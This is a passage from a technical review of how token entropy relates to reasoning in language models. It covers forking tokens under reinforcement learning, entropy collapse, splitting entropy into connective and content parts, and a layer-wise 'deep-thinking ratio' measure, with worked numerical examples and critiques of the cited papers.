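If learning happens mainly at forks, a trained model should choose the same tokens as the base model it started from almost everywhere else. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* with four pairs of base and trained models. Each base model solved problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, always taking its most probable token, and the researchers recorded which token the trained model would have chosen at each position. The two models' choices differed at 1 to 4 percent of positions. In nearly all of these cases, the trained model's choice was among the base model's top five candidates, and on average it ranked a little below second. (The paper's text reports no exceptions, but its table lists exceptions at 0.01 to 0.12 percent of positions.) The base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher where the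 choices differed than where they matched.

Next, Akgül and colleagues let the base model write, but replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two differed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, as it had to, because when both models always take their most probable token, correcting every disagreement produces the trained model's own text. The experiment shows how few corrections are needed, but it is not independent evidence of their effect. Random substitutes from the base model's top 20 candidates did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. That is a weak control, since an unlikely token can spoil a solution wherever it appears.

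A third test is better evidence because its result was not guaranteed. They inserted the trained model's choice only where the *base* model's entropy exceeded 1.2, and left all other disagreements uncorrected. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another, and clearly improved on the base model for the remaining two, while affecting between 1.2 and 8.3 percent of tokens. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a fairly good guide to where reinforcement learning will change something useful, though not to which token to choose.

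Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model to choose better among options it already has, without giving it new abilities. They support this with a method that uses less compute than reinforcement learning. The method starts with a few hundred attempts by the base model. At high-entropy positions only, it raises the probability of tokens from correct attempts and lowers the probability of tokens from wrong ones. In their tests, it matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in three model families.

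*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) supports the finding that the changes are few, but suggests that the role of entropy is more complicated. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one with a cautious method called SimpleRL and the other with DAPO. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models' next-token distributions was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO.

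The team then let the base model write and drew tokens from a trained model only where the two distributions differed markedly. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8 to over 25 percent, the trained model's own level. With DAPO, changing about 280 tokens, or 7.8 percent of the answer, raised accuracy to 44 percent. When the trained model wrote instead, 29 tokens from the base model cancelled SimpleRL's gain, and 173 cancelled DAPO's. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps in both directions, so the gain does not depend on a single choice.

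Under SimpleRL, the changed positions were mostly ones where the base model had been uncertain, but under DAPO, many were ones where it had been confident. Wang and colleagues also used DAPO and found that the entropy of low-entropy tokens hardly changed in training. These findings can both be true, because entropy can stay the same while the preferred token changes. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 before training and 0.01 and 0.99 afterwards, its entropy is 0.08 bits both times, although the two distributions have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. A search for high-entropy tokens would miss this reversal. High entropy is therefore a good but incomplete guide to where training acts, and it works less well for methods that change the model more freely.

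### Why entropy falls in training

Reinforcement learning also changes how much entropy there is to measure. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Without countermeasures, average token entropy fell almost to zero. On average, 73 percent of the fall and 76 percent of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. A simple curve described the relationship between accuracy R and average entropy H throughout a run:

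R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With H in nats, exp(H) is the number of equally likely options that would give an entropy of H, so accuracy rises linearly as this number falls. Accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero.

The reason for the fall lies in which tokens training rewards. Suppose a model chooses between two approaches with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the likelier approach succeeds more often, training might raise it to 0.9, and entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the rarer approach succeeds more often, training might raise it from 0.2 to 0.3, and entropy *rises* to 0.88 bits. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance. For an idealised model in which every score can change independently, and for one form of the training algorithm, the change in entropy at a position is approximately

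ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p(x), A(x))

where η is the size of the training step and the covariance runs over the possible next tokens. Entropy falls when probable tokens tend to have high advantages. This is usually the case, because a model that is any good already prefers the options that work. In a test run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance, which they calculated over whole answers, stayed positive throughout and closely followed the decline in entropy. It was larger for easy problems than for hard ones.

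A few tokens account for much of the effect. Cui and colleagues measured how far each token's log-probability and advantage were from their averages, then multiplied the two differences. The mean product was 0.003 across all tokens, but 5.65 for the top 0.02 percent. Most of these extreme values probably come from low-probability tokens in failed attempts, because a likely token's log-probability cannot be far above the average. When they restrained the updates for a tiny fraction of the tokens with high products, entropy stayed much higher and the 32B model's average accuracy rose from 45.8 to as much as 52.2 percent. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that their estimate relies on an unrealistic assumption that different positions are equivalent, and that the method may penalise tokens useful for exploration.

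The collapse can be avoided. Many training methods cap the factor by which an update can raise a token's probability, usually at 1.2. The cap makes no difference to a token that already has a probability of 0.9, but it keeps a token at 0.01 from rising above 0.012. It therefore mainly slows the rise of rare tokens, which is what increases entropy. DAPO sets the upper limit at 1.28, and *Sparse but Critical* reports that entropy collapsed under the standard limit but rose steadily under the higher one. This explains why Wang and colleagues, who used the higher limit, did not see a collapse. In their 14B model, entropy increased most at the tokens where it was already high, and 87 percent of the positions in the top 20 percent were the same before and after training, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

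Lower entropy does not by itself make a model better or worse. Cui and colleagues artificially held entropy at different levels and saw no relationship between the level and accuracy, though they note that other training set-ups produce different patterns. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting results, including improvements from training that deliberately minimises entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training, describes runs in which low entropy went with productive learning, and advises reading entropy together with accuracy on held-out problems.

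An entropy reading therefore means little without the model's training history. An entropy of 0.3 bits may be unremarkable in a base model but among the highest in a model whose entropy has collapsed. With a fixed threshold such as 0.672, almost no tokens in the second model would count as forks, while with a rule that takes the top 20 percent, some always would, however low their entropy. If entropy at a choice between two approaches falls from 1 bit to almost zero, the model now almost always takes the same approach, though both may still lead to the right answer.

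Such a fall doesn't change the nominal computation, and the effective computation could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The experiments on forking tokens changed how a program samples from the final distribution, which tokens a model learns from, or which of two models supplies the next word. The results are good evidence that choices at high-entropy positions affect which direction a solution takes and what a model can learn from it, but none of the experiments tested whether the model computes more at those positions.

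## Do high-entropy tokens mark decisions or choices of wording?

At a high-entropy token, a model may be choosing between two approaches to a problem or between two ways of saying the same thing, and the entropy can be the same in both cases. Several experiments suggest that most high-entropy tokens are not strategic decisions, but that some, including connectives such as "but" and "because", do change the answer.

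Most of the entropy in a long trace cannot be uncertainty about the final answer. In the AIME traces that Wang, Yu and colleagues sampled, a fifth of the tokens had an entropy above 0.97 bits. At that rate, the token entropies in a 4,000-token trace add up to at least 776 bits. When a model samples its own text at a temperature of 1, this sum equals, on average, the entropy of the whole trace. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so its entropy is at most 10 bits. Uncertainty about the answer therefore makes up at most about 1.3 percent of the total. The rest concerns the method, the order of the steps, how much the model checks its work, and the wording.

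### Replacing a token and continuing

The most direct way to find out whether a token affects the answer is to replace it and regenerate the rest of the text. Researchers cut a finished trace just before the token, append one candidate, let the model continue many times, and record the final answers, then repeat the process with another candidate. If the distributions of answers clearly differ, the choice of token affected the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test and found forking tokens in some surprising places, including punctuation marks.

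The size of the effect can be expressed in bits. If A is the final answer and x is a candidate token with probability p(x), the effect is

I = H(A) − Σ p(x) H(A | x)

Here H(A) is the entropy of the final answers when the model picks the token itself, and H(A | x) is their entropy given that the token is x. The difference is the mutual information between the token and the answer, which is how much the choice of token reduces uncertainty about the answer on average. The table gives three invented cases for a problem that the model answers with either 12 or 7.

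| Candidates and probabilities | Token entropy | Continuations that end in 12 | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "begin" or "start" (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 70% after either word | 0 |
| "thus" or "wait" (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 90% after "thus", 10% after "wait" | 0.53 bits |
| Right or wrong digit (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 bits | All after the right digit, none after the wrong one | 0.08 bits |

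This quantity can never exceed the token's entropy. A low-entropy token therefore can't add much variety to a model's answers, while a high-entropy token may or may not. Replacing the digit changes the answer every time, but the digit adds little variety because the model rarely writes a wrong one. A test that substitutes tokens regardless of their probability would still count the digit as a fork.

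Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, used such a test because they thought entropy alone was misleading. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact, so every response ends in "yes" or "no". At one position in a response, the leading candidates were "company" and "company's". The entropy was high, but the two continuations meant practically the same thing. They write that entropy-based methods often mistake such positions for forks, but do not report how often.

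The method starts with a response in which the model always chose the most probable token. At each of the five positions with the highest entropy, it substitutes each of the three most probable alternatives in turn and generates ten continuations at a temperature of 0.7. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one substitute, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original. In one example, the forks are choices between "transferred" and "financial", between "2024" and "2023", and between "different" and "consistent".

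Which words passed the test depended on how the model was trained. In a model that learned from human explanations before reinforcement learning, common forks included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income", which relate directly to the task. In a model trained only by reinforcement learning, they included "but", "because", "if" and "possible". Pang and colleagues take the second list as a sign that this model had not learned the steps the task requires. Connectives can also be real forks, since at those positions at least one substitute led to a different answer most of the time.

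This version of the test can find forks that don't exist, because it compares the new answers with a single original answer. Suppose the model's continuations are split between two numbers, and 40 percent disagree with the original answer whichever token is used. With ten continuations for each of three substitutes, there is still a 42 percent chance that at least one substitute will produce six or more disagreements. Generating continuations from the original token as well would expose the problem. The method also misses any forks outside the high-entropy positions it checks. Checking five positions already takes 150 continuations, and checking every position in a 5,000-token trace would take 150,000.

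### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's whole answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues later used it to detect made-up answers. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then applies the entropy formula to the total probability of each group. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of France ten times, it might answer "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the three versions of "Paris" leaves two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

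For a mathematics problem, the program can group the traces that reach the same final number. H(A) in the resampling formula is then the semantic entropy of the answers the model could still reach from that point in the trace, and I is the average amount by which the next token reduces it. In effect, a resampling test tracks semantic entropy from token to token. Semantic entropy is usually computed only once per question, so it can indicate that a model is unsure of its answer but not where in the trace the answer was settled.

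The grouping also determines what counts as a decision. If a model can solve a problem by algebra or by drawing a diagram, and both methods lead to 47, the semantic entropy of the answers is zero. A resampling test that compares only final answers would show no fork at the token where the model picked a method. Researchers have to classify what the model is doing partway through the trace to detect the choice of method.

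### Planning phrases

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated planning tokens from execution tokens by looking for planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach" or "but the problem mentions that". They collected all sequences of three to five tokens from a large set of successful solutions and used a language model to group those with similar meanings. They then kept the 20 percent of groups that appeared in the most solutions, assuming that planning phrases recur across many different problems. They counted every token within one of these phrases as a planning token and all others, including those in calculations, formatting and ordinary prose, as execution tokens.

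Most planning tokens were among the 30 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that many of the other high-entropy tokens are variations in phrasing or calculation that leave the overall approach unchanged.

These two findings are compatible because planning tokens are rare. If they make up 4 percent of a trace, and 60 percent of them are among the 30 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, then they are twice as likely as an average token to be in that group but make up only 8 percent of it. Entropy is a useful clue to where planning happens, but selecting tokens by entropy also picks up many that are unrelated to planning.

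The 10 percent figure probably underestimates how many high-entropy tokens are decisions. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe their list of phrases as precise but incomplete, and a word like "thus" or "wait" counts only as part of a listed phrase. A choice between two digits can also decide the answer without being part of a plan. The list also includes some unimportant tokens. After a model writes "let's try a different", the next word is almost certain to be "approach" or something similar, but it still counts as a planning token.

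The distinction matters for interpreting the fall in entropy during training. Wang, Xu and colleagues also measured the variety of planning phrases, using the entropy of how often each phrase occurred. They call this "semantic entropy", the same name as the measure described above, which applies to whole answers rather than phrases within traces. In the Qwen models, token entropy fell while the variety of planning phrases, accuracy and trace length rose. Execution tokens are so numerous that they largely determine the average entropy, which can therefore fall as a model becomes more certain about its calculations, even if it uses a wider range of strategies.

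They then changed the training to favour planning tokens. At each planning token, their method, HICRA, raises the advantage by a fifth of its absolute value, so an advantage of 1 in a successful attempt becomes 1.2 and one of −1 in a failed attempt becomes −0.8. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0 percent on AIME 2024 with HICRA and 24.9 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. Results with Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. When the training instead rewarded entropy at every token, Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 57.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 77.6 percent with ordinary training and 80.2 percent with HICRA. This is good evidence against encouraging entropy everywhere. It does not show whether planning phrases are a better target than the high-entropy tokens that Wang, Yu and colleagues trained on, because the entropy reward applied to all tokens.

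### Averaging over a window

A choice between synonyms usually produces a single spike in entropy, after which the text continues as before. When a model is unsure how to proceed, the uncertainty may last for several tokens. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, therefore averaged entropy over a short window:

H̄ₜ = (Hₜ + Hₜ₊₁ + … + Hₜ₊w₋₁) / w

where w is the number of tokens in the window, which starts at the token being scored. Suppose the entropies at a choice between "company" and "company's" and the three tokens after it are 1, 0, 0 and 0 bits. The average is 0.25 bits. Elsewhere, four consecutive tokens have 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 bits, an average of 0.6. Single-token entropy ranks the synonym higher, while window entropy ranks the longer stretch of uncertainty higher.

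In tests on models that work with both images and text, window entropy identified tokens critical to the reasoning better than single-token entropy did, as measured by F1. F1 combines the share of selected tokens that are critical with the share of critical tokens that are selected. Windows of 4 to 8 tokens worked best, while windows of 16 to 32 tokens diluted the signal with too many predictable tokens. The advantage of window entropy was largest when only the highest-scoring tokens were selected.

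This result is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they chose the critical tokens. If they chose words that sound like reasoning, a high score shows agreement with that list, but not necessarily an effect on the answer. Their training method generates extra attempts wherever window entropy exceeds a threshold, but the main ablations remove other parts of the method, so they do not show how much the window contributed.

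Averaging entropy over a window can also hide a real decision. If a 1-bit choice between "thus" and "wait" is followed by three certain tokens, the window average is the same as for the choice between "company" and "company's". Window entropy is better for finding stretches where uncertainty persists than for finding the token that resolves it.

### Separating connectives from content

Many high-entropy tokens are connectives, so another approach is to separate them from everything else. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into scaffold tokens, meaning connectives and formatting, and content tokens, meaning all the rest. They can then split the entropy at every position exactly:

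H = H_b(s) + s · H_S + (1 − s) · H_C

Here s is the total probability of all scaffold tokens. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the next token will be scaffold or content:

H_b(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

H_S is the uncertainty about *which* scaffold token the model would write if it wrote one, and H_C is the same uncertainty for content tokens. Calculating them requires rescaling the probabilities within each group to add up to 1.

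Suppose a model has just finished a step. It has a 50 percent chance of writing a connective, and "so", "thus", "now" and "then" are equally likely. If it goes straight to the content, it is almost sure what to write, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the two candidates. Then H_b = 1 bit, H_S = 2 bits and H_C = 0.08 bits, which gives

H = 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 2.04 bits

At another position, in the middle of a calculation, the model has only a 2 percent chance of writing a connective, and only one connective is possible. Three content tokens are equally likely, so H_C = 1.58 bits:

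H = 0.14 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1.58 = 1.69 bits

Raw entropy is higher after the finished step, even though the content of what comes next is almost certain there. Content entropy is about twenty times higher in the middle of the calculation, so a researcher looking for forks would choose a different position with each measure.

Papamichalis and Ruane give an exact condition for such reversals. Let G be the surplus, H − H_C, let δ be the difference in content entropy between two positions, and let γ be the difference in surplus. The raw entropies then differ by δ + γ, and the two rankings disagree whenever

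δ(δ + γ) < 0

In the example, δ is −1.50 and γ is 1.85, so δ + γ is 0.35 and the product is negative. The surplus can also be negative. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a connective, with only one connective possible, and a 50% chance of writing one of eight equally likely content tokens. The raw entropy is then 2.5 bits, which is less than the content entropy of 3 bits.

Content entropy ignores how likely the model is to write any content at all. If a model has a 99 percent chance of writing "wait" and would otherwise choose evenly among eight content tokens, content entropy is 3 bits, higher than at either of the two positions above, while raw entropy is only 0.11 bits. The term (1 − s) · H_C corrects for this by weighting content entropy by the probability that the model writes content. It is 0.03 bits here, compared with 1.55 bits in the middle of the calculation.

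This seems to matter in practice. When Papamichalis and Ruane had the general Qwen2.5-1.5B model write its own solutions, only 16 percent of the tokens in the top fifth by raw entropy were also in the top fifth by content entropy, less than the 20 percent expected by chance. In a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, the overlap was 57 percent. The general model was nearly certain of almost every token, with an average entropy of 0.09 nats, so many of the tokens in its top fifth cannot have had high entropy.

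### How much of the entropy comes from connectives?

Papamichalis and Ruane applied the decomposition to 13 models with up to three billion parameters. Their main list of scaffold tokens contained 71 connectives plus formatting, and excluded mathematical operators. The table shows how the average entropy divides among the three terms. The last column covers the 20 percent of positions with the highest entropy and gives the share they class as scaffold-driven, presumably because the scaffold terms outweigh the content term. All figures are percentages and come from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

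| Model | Scaffold or content? | Which scaffold token? | Which content token? | Scaffold-driven share of top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring the same reference solutions** | | | | |
| GPT-2 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.9 | 9.7 | 79.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.8 | 7.7 | 73.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 14.7 | 67.2 | 27.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 19.4 | 20.9 | 59.7 | 41.4 |
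| **Writing their own solutions** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9 | 12.2 | 76.9 | 35.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 20.3 | 17.5 | 62.2 | 34.6 |

On the reference solutions, the scaffold-driven share was 0 to 3 percent in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. It was 19 to 24 percent in the general, coding and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and 26 to 41 percent in the models trained on mathematics or distilled from R1. The share may be so low in GPT-2 and Pythia because their predictions of the content were uncertain nearly everywhere. GPT-2's average entropy was 2.89 nats, compared with 0.49 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

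Comparing models that share a tokeniser removes some of the other differences between them. Relative to Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding code to the training data, doubling the number of parameters or tuning the model to follow instructions changed the scaffold-driven share by less than four points. Training on mathematics raised it by about seven points, and distillation from R1 added another fourteen. However, these are published models and may also differ in other ways.

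The gap also closes when the models write their own solutions, where the general model's share is 35 percent, about the same as the distilled model's. The tiers therefore depend partly on the text. A model trained to write long traces may have higher entropy on a short reference solution because the style differs from its own.

Even the highest share, 41 percent, leaves most high-entropy positions driven by content. But "content" here includes everything outside the scaffold list, whether or not it affects the solution. The choices between "begin" and "start" and between "company" and "company's" both count entirely as content. Separating connectives from other words therefore doesn't separate wording from meaning. The scaffold list is also a matter of judgement, although the formula holds for any list. The same method could divide the vocabulary into three groups, so that line breaks and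 "wait" are counted separately.

### Can a connective be a decision?

Connectives may be where a model commits to a strategy, which is a reason not to set them aside. Suppose a model writes "thus" or "but" with equal probability, always gives 12 after "thus", and always gives 7 after "but". Content entropy is zero at the position of the answer, because the connective already determines which number follows. A search for content entropy there would miss the choice between 12 and 7.

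Papamichalis and Ruane accept this objection and try to measure how often it applies. They calculate the mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it. This would be zero if the connective made no difference to that token, and it is 1 bit in the example, where knowing the connective removes all doubt between 12 and 7. In R1-Distill-1.5B, they measured 0.81 nats, or nearly 1.2 bits (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.85 nats), so connectives in this model are closely linked to the content token that follows.

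A link between a connective and the next word is weaker evidence than a link between a connective and the answer. Some of the link with the next word may reflect grammar. A model is more likely to continue with "the" after "because" than after "wait", and "the" counts as content because it is not on the main list of connectives. The measure can also miss a connective whose effect appears only later in the trace. Papamichalis and Ruane note that a positive value shows that connectives affect the variety of later content, but not by how much. They cite *Where Reasoning Breaks* (Park and Lei, 2026), which controls connectives to select among lines of reasoning, as more direct evidence of such an effect.

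*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that suppressing words such as "wait" reduced accuracy only slightly. This suggests that many uses of "wait" are unnecessary, but the decision to check a calculation may still matter, because a model that cannot write "wait" may write "let me verify" instead. Average accuracy could also change little if suppression stopped the model from correcting mistakes on some problems but kept it from abandoning right answers on others.

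Training experiments have not yet shown whether it is better to encourage variety in content or in all tokens. Papamichalis and Ruane trained small Qwen models under three conditions. The models solved 39.6 percent of problems in at least one of eight attempts with no entropy reward, 38.0 percent with a reward for content entropy, and 43.2 percent with a reward for raw entropy. None of the differences was statistically significant. In the initial runs with these small models, only 3 to 9 percent of single attempts succeeded. In most groups every attempt at a problem failed, so there was no difference in reward for training to learn from. In two runs with a stronger mathematics model, average entropy fell by 0.13 nats. About 90 percent of that fall came from the model becoming more certain about the content of its solutions, and little came from it settling on a few standard connectives.

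## Can the model's layers show which tokens take more work?

The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how uncertain the model's final prediction is, but not how that prediction developed across the layers. Two tokens can have the same entropy even if the model favoured one from an early layer and the other only at the end. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) treat a prediction that keeps changing until late in the network as a sign of more thinking. Their deep-thinking ratio (DTR) is the share of tokens in a response whose predictions settle only in the last layers.

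### The deep-thinking ratio

For each token that the model generates, the method takes four steps:

1. Apply the logit lens at every layer, which gives a provisional distribution for each layer from 1 to L, the last.
2. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. At the last layer it is zero by definition.
3. Find the settling depth, which is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less.
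4. Count the token as a "deep-thinking token" if its settling depth is at least 0.85 × L, rounded up.

DTR is the number of deep-thinking tokens divided by the number of generated tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 36 layers. Since 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, a token counts as deep-thinking if it settles in layers 31 to 36.

The table shows made-up divergences for three tokens in a ten-layer model. A token counts as taking more work only if it settles at layer 9 or 10.

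| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" after "instead" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "47" after "62 - 15 =" | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 9 |
| A token that departs again | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 2 |

The first token settles at layer 3 and the second at layer 9, so a response with only these two tokens would have a DTR of 50 percent.

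Chen and colleagues plotted the divergences for one of GPT-OSS-120B's answers to a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Function words and templated words such as "and", "is" and "boxed" (part of the command that puts a frame around the final answer) often settled at fairly shallow layers. The tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled late, as did answer symbols such as "13" and "(D)". When "13" came up again later in the response, it surfaced in earlier layers. We would expect this if the model has to work out a number the first time and can copy it afterwards. In "42 + 20 = 62, 62 - 15 = 47", for example, it would work out the first 62 and could copy the second. The plot covers a single response, chosen to motivate the measure, so it can't show how regular the pattern is.

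Because DTR is a share of tokens, it does not measure the total work in a response. Chen and colleagues print two answers by GPT-OSS-120B to the same AIME problem. The wrong answer has 27,724 tokens and a DTR of 13.9 percent, and the right one has 3,725 tokens and a DTR of 19.0 percent. The wrong answer therefore contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times the roughly 710 in the right one.

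The same issue arises with GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning levels, which a user sets in the prompt. At higher levels, the model wrote longer traces and answered more questions correctly, but its DTR fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may be replacing depth with length, and warn that DTR might not be comparable between models or between modes of one model. Length alone would not lower the ratio, so the additional tokens must be less likely to settle late.

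### When has a prediction settled?

The third token in the table shows a weakness in the definition. Its prediction comes close to the final one at layer 2, moves away at layer 3 and returns only at layer 10. The method still gives it a settling depth of 2 and counts it as shallow, although its prediction is far from the final one at eight of the ten layers.

Chen and colleagues try to enforce a "strict notion of settling" by replacing the divergence at each layer with the lowest value so far. For the third token, the running minimums are 0.9, then 0.4 for eight layers, then 0. But the running minimum first falls to 0.5 or below at the same layer as the divergence itself, so this step never changes the result. A stricter rule would use the first layer from which the divergence *stays* at or below 0.5. The first two tokens would remain at layers 3 and 9, and the third would move to layer 10.

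Belrose and colleagues use this stricter kind of rule to define prediction depth, the number of layers after which the most likely token stops changing. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* compares the two approaches on ordinary text by recording the layer where the eventual token first reaches a given rank and the layer where it reaches that rank for the last time. By both measures, function words reach the rank in earlier layers than content words. The choice of rule may therefore matter little for averages over many tokens, but it can still cause individual tokens, such as the third one here, to be misclassified.

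The threshold of 0.5 is also fairly loose. If the final prediction is certain, the divergence at an earlier layer depends only on the probability q that this layer gives to the eventual token:

D = 1 − ½(1 + q) log(1 + q) + ½ q log q

D falls to 0.5 bits when q reaches about 0.29. A layer can therefore count as settled while it gives another token a probability of 0.7 and the eventual token only 0.3. Chen and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, which correspond to q of about 0.58 and 0.10.

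These figures assume logarithms to base 2. The paper does not state the base, but natural logarithms seem unlikely because they would cap the divergence at 0.693. Every token would then settle at layer 1 under the threshold of 0.75, and DTR would always be zero, whereas Chen and colleagues report a range of values for that setting. If they did use natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.5 would be even looser, and a token that the final layer predicts with certainty would settle once its probability reached about 0.12.

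Under the paper's formula, lowering the other setting, the depth fraction of 0.85, widens the band of deep layers included in the count. The paper mistakenly says that this narrows the band. In a model with 36 layers, a fraction of 0.95 includes only the last two layers, and 0.8 includes the last eight.

The choice of distance matters more. When Chen and colleagues used KL divergence instead, the relation between DTR and accuracy on AIME 2025 changed from strongly positive to strongly negative. They attribute this to KL divergence being unstable when early predictions are flat. But they also kept the threshold at 0.5, which is much stricter for KL divergence, so the comparison changes both the distance and the strictness. If the final layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer must give that token a probability of at least 0.71 to count as settled, compared with 0.29 under the original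 distance.

### A lean towards confident tokens

DTR also depends partly on how confident the final prediction is. Suppose an early layer's distribution is flat, with the same probability for every token in the vocabulary. Its divergence from the final prediction is very close to 1 bit if that prediction is certain, but 0 if that prediction is also flat, in which case the token settles immediately.

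The second case never occurs in practice, because no useful model ends with a flat distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a final prediction spread evenly over 1,000 of them would still diverge from a flat one by 0.93 bits. The dependence matters more at the middle layers, where the lens shows fewer likely tokens. Suppose a layer gives eight candidates a probability of 1/8 each. The table shows how far this distribution diverges from three possible final distributions over the same candidates.

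| Final distribution | Final entropy | Divergence | Settled at this layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0 bits | 0.72 bits | No |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1 bit | 0.55 bits | No |
| Four equally likely tokens | 2 bits | 0.31 bits | Yes |

In general, a final distribution that is even over several tokens counts as settled once a layer gives those tokens a combined probability of about 0.29. If the model is certain of one token, that token alone must reach 0.29. A model choosing among "so", "thus", "now" and "then" can therefore settle earlier than it would on a digit it is sure of, even if no single word stands out.

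This is reasonable, because the later layers did more in the first row, where they eliminated seven candidates, than in the third, where they eliminated four. But it means that DTR mixes the depth at which a prediction forms with the confidence it ends with. A high DTR could come from either, which matters for interpreting its link with accuracy.

Some of the flatness in early layers may come from how the distributions are calculated. The logit lens normally rescales a layer's vector before applying the output matrix, but Chen and colleagues' printed formula omits this step. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the vectors grow rapidly with depth. Without rescaling, the small vectors of early layers would produce small scores, which softmax turns into a nearly flat distribution. It is unclear whether the code follows the printed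 formula.

### Following entropy through the layers

Not every model starts with a flat distribution. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to 12 models with up to nine billion parameters and calculated the entropy at every layer. Entropy started high and fell gradually in the GPT models, but in the Llama models it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. When an early layer puts all its probability on a token that the final distribution excludes, the divergence between the two is 1 bit, however confident the final prediction is. The bias towards confident tokens may therefore be stronger in some model families than in others.

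Ali and colleagues call the sequence of entropies an entropy profile. They interpret a rise from one layer to the next as *expansion* of the set of candidates, and a fall as *pruning*. If one layer gives four candidates a probability of 1/4 each and the next gives eight candidates 1/8 each, entropy rises from 2 to 3 bits. If a later layer gives one candidate all the probability, entropy falls to zero.

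To check this interpretation, they defined a layer's candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60 percent of the probability. In four models, the rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates was 0.74 to 0.88. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates, which supports the idea that one set grows and shrinks. Entropy cannot detect when one candidate replaces another. If one layer gives "12" all the probability and the next gives it all to "7", entropy is zero at both layers even though the prediction has changed completely. A measure based on divergence would detect the change, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two layers is 1 bit.

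Entropy profiles also differed between tasks. Ali and colleagues asked models to continue a short story, count its words or name its main idea, then tried to identify the task from the profiles alone. A simple classifier that compares each profile with the most similar ones scored 95 to 98 on a scale where 50 is chance. In a separate test with Gemma-2-2B, it scored 90 using all layers and 77 using only the last, so the intermediate layers add information beyond the final entropy. But the three tasks also lead to different kinds of text, and profiles distinguished poems, scientific pieces and chat logs just as well. A distinctive profile therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a distinctive kind of reasoning.

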